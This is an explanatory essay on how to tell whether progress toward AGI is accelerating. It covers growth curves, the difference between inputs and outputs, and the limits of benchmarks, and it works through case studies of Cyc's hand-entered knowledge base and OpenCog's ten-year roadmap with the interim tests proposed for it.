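# Whether Progress Toward AGI Is Accelerating, and How to Judge an Early Project's Rate of Progress

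## What it means for progress toward AGI to accelerate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Researchers set different thresholds for it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) require a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and note that some people think AGI has already arrived.

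Progress toward AGI accelerates when its rate rises on a stated scale. Anyone who claims acceleration has to state the scale, because the same results can show progress speeding up on one scale and continuing at a constant rate on another.

The claim is especially hard to check for an early project, meaning one that aims at AGI but whose results don't show how far away it is. A railway company that has laid 60 kilometres of a 100-kilometre line knows how much remains, but an AI developer doesn't. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out in the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that AI systems have repeatedly gone from poor scores on a test to nearly perfect ones without anyone learning how many more tests lie ahead. There may be one more layer of capability to master, or ten. A project can therefore run for decades and still be early,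 and nobody can predict when it will reach AGI from its measured rate of progress without knowing the remaining distance.

Large decisions still depend on the rate. Funders have to judge whether the next sum will buy as much progress as the last. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*, OpenAI's chief executive holds that when intelligence increases linearly, its economic value grows faster than exponentially. If so, even steady progress could justify steeply rising budgets, though Altman has an interest in this claim because OpenAI depends on such budgets. Forecasts have already moved much earlier. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. Governments have to plan for a wide range of dates. Ord's 80 percent interval runs from about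 three years to more than a hundred, and Ord wants governments to hedge against an early arrival while also building treaties and institutions that take many years.

### Four kinds of growth

Let y stand for whatever is growing and t for time in years, with y starting at 1.

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Its formula is y = a + bt, so when a and b are both 1, the series is 1, 2, 3, 4.

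A quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same factor each year. Its formula is y = a × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time, which stays constant as y grows. With a doubling time of one year, a quantity that starts at 1 grows to 2, 4 and then 8.

When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose it is 12 months in the first year, 6 in the second and 3 in the third. A quantity that starts at 1 then doubles once, twice and four times in successive years, reaching 2, 8 and 128. One formula that fits these values is y = 2^(2^t − 1), where t is the number of years elapsed and the exponent is the number of doublings so far.

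An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then slows toward a ceiling. Its formula is y = L/(1 + αe^(−βt)), where L is the ceiling, β is the early growth rate and α fixes the starting point. With L = 100, α = 99 and β = 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), the curve starts at 1 and nearly doubles each year at first.

| Growth | Formula | Years 0 to 3 | Gain in each year | Doublings completed |
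|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1.6, 2 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Faster than exponential | 2^(2^t − 1) | 1, 2, 8, 128 | 1, 6, 120 | 0, 1, 3, 7 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5 | 1.0, 1.9, 3.6 | 0, 1.0, 2.0, 2.9 |

Some faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time and some does not, and discussions of AI often confuse the two. If the doubling time halves every calendar year, as in the table, y is enormous after a decade but still finite. Suppose instead that the doubling time halves with every doubling, so that the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together then take four years, at which point the formula gives infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that reaching infinity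 in a finite time requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink toward zero, which is unlikely in real research. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 is faster than exponential, but it does not by itself imply that growth will become infinite in a finite time.

### Why "exponentially accelerating" can mean two things

On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 7 to 8. A logarithmic scale uses equal distances for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 4 to 8 or from 500 to 1,000. The last column of the table is a logarithmic scale because it counts doublings.

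Exponential growth speeds up on the ordinary scale, with yearly gains of 1, 2 and 4. On the logarithmic scale it rises by one doubling a year, which is a straight line. Someone who calls progress "exponentially accelerating" may mean only that the yearly gains are growing while the doubling time stays constant. Or they may mean that the doubling time is shrinking, which bends the line upward on the logarithmic scale too. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. The exponential series reaches a thousand times the present level in about ten years, and the faster series reaches it in about three and a half.

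Even careful researchers use "acceleration" loosely. O'Neill and colleagues write that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, then call this an acceleration. Growth with a fixed doubling time accelerates on an ordinary scale but is steady on a logarithmic one. A series can even accelerate on the first scale while slowing on the second. For example, the series 1, 4, 9, 16 has rising gains (3, 5, 7) but shrinking multiples (4, 2.25, 1.8). Readers can at least convert computing power between the two scales, but the capability of an AI system has no agreed scale with equal steps.

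### Why early data cannot identify the curve

In year 3, the S-curve in the table reaches about 7.5 and the exponential reaches 8, a difference that a measurement error of ten percent would hide. By year 7, the S-curve is at 56 and the exponential is at 128. A second S-curve, with a ceiling of 1,000, is even harder to distinguish from the exponential.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
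|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the equation behind the curve. An S-curve grows at the rate k × (1 − y/L) × y. The term in brackets slows growth as y approaches the ceiling L. While y is small compared with L, the term is close to 1 and has almost no effect; in year 3 of the example it is 0.925. Early data therefore contain a lot of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling or the turning point, when yearly gains stop rising. If the term took effect only once y reached half the ceiling, even an unlimited number of perfect measurements taken before that point would fit every higher ceiling equally well.

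Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, the count had passed ten times that number.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the results of 15 leading models from METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The fit put the turning point at June 2025, which had already passed. The S-curve had a much smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because METR had fitted its line to logarithms, which give a doubling the same weight anywhere on the curve, while squared errors on the raw numbers depend mostly on the few newest and strongest models. Ge and colleagues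 say that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) reports that the next model to come out did not follow the predicted flattening. Alexander compares the episode to forecasts of solar power, which year after year wrongly expected growth to level off.

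But one failed S-curve does not establish an exponential. Ge and colleagues also propose that AI capability is a product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. In their account, basic language models flattened just as training in step-by-step reasoning took off, so the product of the two looked exponential throughout. Such growth lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving. The airspeed record, one of Alexander's examples, climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had sufficient reason to pay for the next. When the causes of a trend are completely unknown, Alexander suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 2 in 9 chance, or 22 percent, of ending within two years. This is a reasonable default because the shape of the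 curve reveals so little about when the trend will end.

### Inputs and outputs

A project's inputs are the money, staff, computing power and code that go into it, and its outputs are what the resulting system can do. A team can count inputs from the first day, long before it has a capable system to test, so early on it is tempted to report them as progress.

The inputs to AI have grown exponentially for a decade or more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain.

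How much capability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds is a separate question. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Altman has proposed, in a list reproduced by Windows Central, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, a tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability whether resources go from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Capability would therefore rise by equal yearly steps while resources grew exponentially, and would stop rising if they stayed constant. If investment and algorithms stood still and only hardware kept improving at 1.5 times a year, progress would continue at about 18 percent of its former pace (the logarithm of 1.5 to base 10 is 0.18). Genewein and colleagues write that exponential inputs may yield linear growth in capability, exponential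 growth, or anything in between.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out one exponential case. It measures output by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of computing power's growth rate, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. The model assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing it themselves, which is what many people have in mind when they speak of acceleration.

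Computer chips show the same dependence over half a century. Chip density has doubled on a regular schedule, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They conclude that exponential growth came from a large increase in research effort, which offset a fall in what each researcher achieved. A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder", arguing that the need for more people is no surprise: after 25 doublings a chip is some 32 million times as dense as it was, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. The objection is about how to measure progress. Each researcher achieves far less than in the 1970s if progress is counted in doublings, but well over a million times more if it is counted in density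 added. On either measure, the doublings would have slowed without the extra researchers, unless each researcher had become more productive in some other way.

### What a benchmark is

Researchers measure outputs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, used to score and compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, so it cannot exceed 100 percent. Ge and colleagues note that such a score therefore cannot grow exponentially for long, and a flattening near the top may mean only that the test has no harder tasks left. Researchers avoid this limit by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, or by combining many benchmarks into one index. Neither method measures abilities that the tasks leave out. Ord observes that a system with perfect results on METR's tasks might still lack creativity or the ability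 to keep learning, and so fall short of human intelligence.

### What the nine cases test

Cyc, an attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, tests whether counting inputs, in this case facts entered, can measure progress. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, set out a ten-year roadmap, and comparing it with the project's later record tests how well members of an early project predict their own pace. Two further cases concern human judgement more generally. Surveys of researchers show how far specialists believed their fields had come and whether they thought the pace was rising. Studies of software developers compare the speed-up people think they get from AI with the measured speed-up.

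The question about METR's time horizons is whether their doubling time has held constant or begun to shrink. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a similar change in four indexes of capability, which tests whether acceleration appears in more than one measure. The next case, an argument about scales, tests whether a finding of acceleration holds when the same models are measured on a different scale. The last two cases come from companies whose AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's figures for 2026 raise the question of how much of a measured speed-up in research work becomes faster progress in AI, and OpenAI's records of research done by its agents raise the question of whether a growing volume of automated work amounts to acceleration.

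## Cyc and progress counted in facts entered

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began a project called Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He aimed to give a machine common sense by having people write it down.

Lenat came to this plan after two earlier programs had stalled. AM, from the mid-1970s, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for exploring them. It rediscovered the prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to find. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, and in 1981 it helped Lenat win a space-battle game tournament. But it also stopped finding new things unless Lenat kept adding good rules and deleting bad ones. Lenat concluded that people avoid running out in this way because they have an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, and that a machine would need the same knowledge.

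Lenat (1995) gives examples of the everyday knowledge Cyc needed, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Books leave this knowledge out because readers already have it. Cyc's staff wrote each piece as an assertion in CycL, a formal language based on logic. Some assertions are facts ("Socrates is human") and some are rules ("if something is human, it is mortal"). An inference engine, a program that chains assertions together, can then derive that Socrates is mortal. Many assertions hold only by default, so someone can enter that birds fly and later add that penguins don't.

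### How growth was supposed to feed itself

Lenat compared the work to priming a pump. To read a sentence, a machine needs knowledge that isn't in the sentence. In "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", a reader has to know the sizes of sheep and writing instruments to tell which meaning of "pen" applies. The more Cyc contained, the more text it could translate into CycL, and each new text would help it read the next. At first people would enter everything. Later they would only correct the system's translations, and eventually it would read without help. Once it had absorbed what people had written, it would run its own experiments.

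To express this expectation as a formula, suppose Cyc holds K assertions, people add h more each year, and the system learns r new ones a year for each assertion it already holds. The total then grows by h + rK a year. If r is zero, all growth comes from the staff, but if r is positive, the system's own contribution grows with K and exceeds the staff's once rK is greater than h. With a million assertions and 100,000 hand-made additions a year, that requires an r above 0.1. Judging whether that point is near therefore requires knowing r, and a rising K reveals little about r because hiring more people also raises K.

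Lenat's dated forecasts of the changeover, and of the steps toward it, ran as follows.

| Forecast made | What Lenat and colleagues expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, in about 150 person-years | By 1990 the team had turned from the articles to the knowledge that articles take for granted |
| About 1990 | Cyc would be ready to learn by reading in 1995 | In 1995 it could not learn from news articles |
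| 1995 | Cyc would learn by reading and by discovery within ten years | In 2006 only about half of the assertions that its software drew from text were correct |
| 2001 | With volunteers on the internet, Cyc would hold 100 million assertions by 2007 and all human knowledge by 2011 | It held about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2016 | Cyc was essentially done | In 2023 staff still checked each new assertion by hand |

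The Cyc team predicted in 1990 that the changeover was about five years away, and in 1995 that it was up to ten years away. Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on the 1990 forecast at the time. The team had entered about a million assertions in roughly five years and expected the changeover at around ten million. To enter the remaining nine million by 1995, it had to work nine times as fast, before the system had begun to help. The team also estimated that its million assertions made up 0.1 percent of common sense and that the changeover needed at least 10 percent. By that estimate, it needed at least 100 million assertions and had to work about a hundred times as fast.

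The target also kept rising. In WIRED's 1994 interview *CYC-O*, the interviewer reminded Lenat that the number of rules thought sufficient had gone from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat replied that the team had drastically underestimated human ambiguity and needed to enter 20 to 40 million more items over the next decade. By these figures, the team had more left to enter after ten years of work than it had expected to enter in total at the start.

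### What the project counted

| Date | Assertions in Cyc | Cumulative effort or cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | |
| 1995 | 400,000 or 1 million, depending on the count | About 100 person-years |
| 2001–2002 | 1.4 million | About $60 million |
| 2017 | 24.5 million | Well over 1,000 person-years |
| Early 2020s | 30 million | About 2,000 person-years and $200 million |

The two figures for 1995 show how loosely the unit was defined. Whitten's *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (1996), whose text dates from September 1995, gives 400,000 "significant" assertions. Lenat's 1995 article, *CYC*, gives about a million handmade axioms, plus millions more that the system had inferred and stored. Cyc's size in 1995 could differ by a factor of about ten, depending on what one counted.

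The count could also fall when the system improved. Whitten reports that the knowledge base shrank whenever the staff replaced several specific axioms with a more general one. For example, if someone replaces separate entries stating that dogs, cats and horses breathe with a rule that all mammals do, Cyc has fewer entries but can now also infer that whales breathe.

Cyc grew from one million assertions in 1995 to 30 million in the early 2020s, which is almost five doublings, or one every five and a half years. That growth is steady on a logarithmic scale, but an ordinary chart of assertions would have shown it accelerating, much as Lenat hoped.

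Most of the rise came from adding staff. The later totals come from *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an essay on the project's history. Together with Lenat's figures for 1995, they imply that about 9 person-years of work a year produced some 90,000 assertions a year in the first period, and about 70 person-years a year produced 1.1 million in the second. Yearly entry grew about twelvefold while yearly effort grew nearly eightfold, so output per person rose by only about half. These are round numbers, and they don't show a late improvement in which the estimated cost of a new assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Perhaps the knowledge already entered had finally begun to make it easier to add more. But the cost may also have fallen because Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, was by then selling to businesses, and rules that a client has already written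 down are much easier to formalise than unwritten common sense.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc with a prepared list of questions. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001), a post to an internet mailing list, recounts what he found. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink or that food and drink rarely overlap. It had entries for hunger caused by lack of food and for death by starvation, but nothing connecting hunger and starvation. It held the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It had a fact about the Earth's atmosphere but none about the sky being blue. Pratt barely started on his list because the questions were so plainly beyond Cyc's abilities.

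Cyc had about half a million assertions at the time. Finney inferred that whether it could answer a question depended on whether somebody had typed in that particular fact, and that few of the facts led to others. Whitten's figures are consistent with this, since fewer than 30,000 of the 400,000 assertions, under 8 percent, were if-then rules. Cyc could therefore hold many assertions and still have very little ability to derive one fact from another, which the theory of the pump relied on.

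Pratt visited only once, and Cyc did far better in another outside test. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of obscure data, let each team program the material in, and then posed complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. Finney argued persuasively that the two results were compatible. Cyc's staff could enter the relevant knowledge before the Pentagon's test, so it measured how well Cyc reasoned over supplied facts. Pratt was testing how much common sense Cyc covered, and nobody can enter in advance everything a visitor may ask about everyday life. The number of facts entered had roughly tripled by 2001, but Finney doubted that this would have changed Pratt's impression, and could find no sign that the project had invited an outsider back to check.

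Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, examined a set of questions that Cycorp had generated from Cyc to test other AI systems. He found that they drew on a huge taxonomy of things with properties and "a random collection of inference techniques". One template, about whether an object would be damaged when it hit concrete, accounted for 247 questions, so here too the count overstated how varied the questions were.

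### Lenat's defence

Lenat held throughout that machine intelligence had no shortcut and that somebody had to do the tedious work first. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) reported that the public was about to see Cyc after 17 years, and Lenat was still predicting a steep rise once volunteers joined in. Fifteen years later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was ready for use. Lenat said most of what remained to be added belonged to special fields such as finance or oncology.

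The best evidence on Lenat's side comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped researchers search records of heart patients. Lenat said in 2019 that the work had required about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already there. If so, two decades of entering general knowledge had saved the staff a lot of work on a new subject. This share measures output, and is a better measure than the total number of assertions. But it is the company's own figure, and it reflects reuse of what people had entered, not learning by the system. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) likewise credits Cyc's tens of millions of rules to a large team that had spent 35 years painstakingly identifying and formalising them.

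Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, proposes combining Cyc with language models, which had by then overtaken it at reading. Lenat and Marcus argue that such models produce plausible text that isn't always correct, while Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each piece of knowledge came from. A language model might, for instance, translate ordinary text into CycL for Cyc to reason about.

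That could be a sensible division of labour, but it abandons the original forecast. Lenat had argued for decades that a machine could learn from text only after people had given it a large store of common sense. By 2023 the programs that read best had learned from text without such a store, and Cyc needed their help to read. Few outsiders have taken up the offer. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) raises similar concerns about language models but describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

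Later verdicts differ mainly in tone. Liu calls Cyc a failure made worse by secrecy, with no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years. Stephen Wolfram, who built the mathematical software Mathematica, calls it a magnificent experiment in *Logic, Math and AI*. He says it at least showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone, though he never managed to use it. The secrecy also limits confidence in Liu's verdict, because Cycorp published no systematic evaluation that would let an outsider judge either way.

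### What an observer could have asked for in 1990

In 1990 a funder could have asked for figures showing whether Cyc's hand-entered facts were beginning to help it learn on its own, even though nobody could have proved then that the plan would fail.

One was a yearly score on questions that outsiders had written and kept secret. The team could have run the same questions on saved copies of Cyc from 1987, 1988 and 1989. If the score hardly moved as the knowledge base grew, more entry was unlikely to produce the changeover. The staff did run test suites, but Whitten describes these as checks on the integrity of the knowledge base and on whether the inference engine worked. A system can pass such checks while lacking most of common sense. Questions like Pratt's also stay useful for a long time. Someone put Pratt's list to ChatGPT, and a poster in the forum thread *AI humor of the day* pointed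 out its wrong answer that San Francisco is not west of New York.

The funder could also have asked what share of new assertions the system had drafted by itself, and how much human time each accepted assertion took, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of r. Around 1990 a single rule took about 80 minutes, including expert interviews and debugging. If Cyc was learning to read, that time should have dropped year by year, well before the system could work alone.

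Lenat's team had made a prediction of this kind in its 1985 plan. It expected each encyclopedia article to require dozens of new concepts at first, but only about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles, because nearly everything a new article mentioned would already be in the system. The team could have plotted the number of new concepts per article from the first month. It gave up this test when it turned away from encyclopedia articles, and a funder could reasonably have asked for another before paying for the next five years.

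## OpenCog and its ten-year roadmap

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, has been trying to build a general intelligence since the 1990s, using a different approach from Cyc's. His designs combine several kinds of memory and learning, and he expects little from them until nearly all the parts work together. One of his projects, OpenCog, published a roadmap to human-level AGI by 2021 but did not reach that goal. Goertzel had argued beforehand that weak early results need not mean a project is failing, and anyone judging an early project has to decide whether that argument holds.

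### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel started his first AI company, Webmind, in the late 1990s. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that the early web had convinced him that AI would emerge from machines all over the world working together without a central owner. He continued the work at a second company, Novamente. In 2008 he founded the OpenCog Foundation, which, according to *Goertzel CV May 2021*, coordinates an international team building an open-source platform for AGI.

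OpenCog began with four main parts. DeSTIN was a vision system that could recognise handwritten digits. MOSES evolved small programs to fit its training data. RelEx analysed sentences with hand-written rules. The developers intended the fourth part, AtomSpace, to connect the other three by storing everything those parts learned as one network of linked items.

In a talk covered by The New Atlantis (2009), Goertzel recalled that three years earlier he had promised a "positive Singularity" within ten years. He meant that machine intelligence would far exceed ours and that the outcome would be good. His latest forecast appears in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, an appeal for partners and investors in a new AGI organisation.

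| Forecast made | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Positive Singularity, if people really tried | 2016 |
| 2009 | The same | 2016 |
| 2011 | "Full-on human level AGI" | 2019–2021 |
| 2026 | Human-level AGI in 12 to 18 months, or quite possibly 36 to 48 | 2027–2030 |

The forecast wait for AGI has shrunk from 8–10 years in 2011 to 1–4 years in 2026. Progress outside Goertzel's team probably explains much of this, since his current agent, OmegaClaw, combines the team's memory and reasoning software with a language model.

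In an online discussion of the roadmap, one OpenCog developer gave the 2011 date about a 12 percent chance of being met, and a colleague thought the work was unlikely to need more than 20 years if funding was adequate. A date with odds that low is a target rather than a forecast, so missing it is only weak evidence against the design.

According to an outside critic's 2019 account, OpenCog's DeSTIN and MOSES components never ran on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. RelEx handled ambiguous sentences poorly and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text. AtomSpace scaled poorly across several machines and never joined the other components into one system. Investors and developers lost interest.

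One of OpenCog's original developers blamed its trouble on a lack of resources. He compared AGI research to astronomy, in which anyone can use binoculars but important discoveries need something like the Hubble telescope. Goertzel had always made his dates conditional on having enough resources, and he closed the 2009 talk by asking for money and programmers, so the missed date is hard to interpret. A lack of money could explain it even if the design was sound, but a flawed design would have failed at any budget. The team never assembled the whole system, so OpenCog's central idea had not been tested by 2021. It still has not been, since Goertzel wrote in 2026 that his group had begun building infrastructure at the necessary scale only in the last few years.

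### Why six parts out of ten may do almost nothing

*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011), published the same year as the roadmap, tries to explain why nobody could tell whether a project was a quarter or three-quarters of the way to its goal. Researchers had plausible tests for a finished AGI, such as whether a robot could earn a university degree, but no agreed test for partial progress. Whenever somebody proposed one, such as answering questions about a story, some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a clever special-purpose program could. They could settle the matter only by having many people spend years trying to pass the test.

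Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts with the idea of a "tricky" property, one that depends so sensitively on how a system is built that a small change in those details can transform the system's overall behaviour. They then suppose that human-level intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", in which several components have to help one another. If ten components are necessary, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly do anything.

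Synergy alone would make interim results weak, but they could still be the best available. So Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy", which holds that for any given task, some much simpler program can outperform any six of the ten components. They think this is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others needs more internal flexibility than one that works alone. They had also found that fitting a process into OpenCog usually took more work than building a similar standalone one.

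The essay gives no scores, but invented ones can illustrate its argument. Suppose the complete system scores 100 on every task, and each missing part divides the score by four. Suppose also that for each task somebody can write a special-purpose program that scores 40 on that task and zero on the others.

| Parts working | General system, any task | Special-purpose program, its own task |
|---|---|---|
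| 6 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 9 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 |

On any single test, a funder will see the special-purpose program beat the general system until all ten of the general system's parts are in place, so the general system will look like the worse investment even with nine. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive interim results, and that comparisons with special-purpose programs may be badly misleading. They add that they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure.

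The example supports the warning about comparisons better than it supports the claim that progress is hard to measure. Each new part multiplies the score by four, which is steady growth on a logarithmic scale. On a test of a thousand questions that nobody can answer by guessing, the six-part system would get about 4 right and the seven-part system about 16. Both scores are very low, but the difference between them is measurable. Progress would be completely hidden only if the interim scores were zero or too close together to distinguish, and the essay gives no reason to expect that.

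Goertzel and Wigmore also compare an unfinished AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which they say may not be much use. The evidence from brain injuries is mixed. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented that planning depends on many processes working together, so damage in any of several areas can impair it. But Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. A brain that has lost a whole faculty can do far more than the ten-part example suggests, although it had all its parts while it was learning.

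### The replies in 2011

Readers of the essay and members of an AGI mailing list proposed ways around the problem. Russell Wallace argued that a single test was of little use because the G in AGI stands for "general", and that only a compound test of many different tasks would be fairly reliable. Fifteen years later, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly predicted that there would probably never be a single test.

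A compound test would help a great deal in the table above. With a hundred kinds of task, one special-purpose program averages 0.4, no better than the six-part system and far worse than the eight-part one. Goertzel responded to such proposals by arguing that a developer could bundle many special-purpose programs, and the bundle would win until the general system was rather advanced. This is true if the developer knows the tasks beforehand.

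Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tests, as the AI researcher Shane Legg had reported doing. Nobody can write a special program for a task that doesn't exist yet. Goertzel objected that the result depends on how the examiner weights the tasks. If one system scores 80 on puzzles and 20 on language, and another scores the reverse, the first wins by 56 to 44 when puzzles count for 60 percent and loses by the same margin when language does. This is a serious problem for ranking rival systems, but it matters less for following one project over time, because a system that improves on every kind of task improves under every weighting.

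Tyler also thought that researchers had solved the problem of testing intelligence. Goertzel replied that they had solved it, at best, for people. A person who is good at verbal analogies tends to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved analogies reasonably well at the time had none of those abilities.

Richard Loosemore largely agreed with the essay but wanted to judge a system by how it had acquired a skill. If he were shown a robot that could make coffee in a strange kitchen, he would want to see its learning history. Goertzel pointed out that a developer could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. But this trick works only if the developer chooses the skill, so an examiner can prevent it by choosing what the system has to learn.

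Goertzel reached nearly the same conclusion in answer to another reader. He said that a test might prevent cheating if testers gave systems a wide range of tasks, not announced in advance, and watched them learn. He predicted that most AGI systems would do very badly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their abilities would then jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and steady progress would follow.

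### Evidence that could separate a sound project from a failing one

If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a project on course for AGI produces weak results until late in its life. Since a project making no progress also produces weak results, an observer can hardly use them to tell the two apart.

Suppose a funder gives OpenCog a 10 percent chance of being on course, and thinks weak interim results are 95 percent likely if it is and 99 percent likely if it isn't. After seeing weak results, the funder should lower the 10 percent only to 9.6. Goertzel was right that such results are no reason to give up on a project, but they are no reason to continue with it either. The case for continuing has to rest entirely on the design. That case is weaker if small details decide whether the whole system works, because a design that exists mostly on paper probably has some of them wrong. Loosemore warned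 of a related trap, in which a system works poorly and no small change to its mechanisms improves it. Goertzel thought careful analysis could find designs that avoid such problems.

A funder needs evidence that is likely if a project is sound and unlikely if it is failing. One such test is to remove parts of the system and measure the loss. In the worked example, removing one of the six parts cuts the system's score by three-quarters, from 0.4 to 0.1. If the parts were separate programs that each handled a sixth of the tasks, removing one would lower the score by about 17 percent. Given a long enough test, the funder could detect synergy this way while the system was still nearly useless. A large loss isn't sufficient to show synergy, because most programs stop working if somebody deletes their database. The team should also have to show that adding a part improves performance on tasks that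 the part doesn't handle. If the critic's account of AtomSpace is right, OpenCog would have failed this test in 2019, since its parts had never really begun to cooperate.

Goertzel accepted that people who share a theory can measure progress within it. He thought it was difficult to measure progress purely by what the system achieves, with no knowledge of its internals. Testing the system with parts removed falls between the two, because an outsider has to be able to switch components off but doesn't have to believe the theory.

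Dated milestones can also separate the two kinds of project if they fall well before the expected jump. Suppose a sound project has a 60 percent chance of meeting a given milestone on time and a failing one has a 15 percent chance. If OpenCog met it, the funder's estimate that the project was sound would rise from 10 percent to 31 percent. If OpenCog missed it, the estimate would fall to 5 percent. The team would have to state the necessary budget in advance so that it couldn't later blame a missed milestone on lack of money. A suitable milestone for OpenCog might have been for its vision and language systems to learn something together that neither could learn alone, by a certain year and with a certain staff. "Human-level AGI by 2021" was no use as a milestone because it came at the end, when the funders had already spent the money.

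### The tests the field proposed

Goertzel had been looking for an interim test since before the roadmap. In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), he proposed an AGI preschool for systems that control a robot or a character in a three-dimensional virtual world. Examiners would test several kinds of intelligence and pay particular attention to learning.

The preschool became one of seven scenarios in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of a 2009 workshop. Goertzel is one of its twelve authors. The other scenarios include learning video games the developers have never seen, passing the school reading curriculum, and making coffee in an unfamiliar house. The paper also lists 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and proposes tasks that test each area within a scenario. It sets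 no order for them, because some researchers start with perception and movement and others with language and logic.

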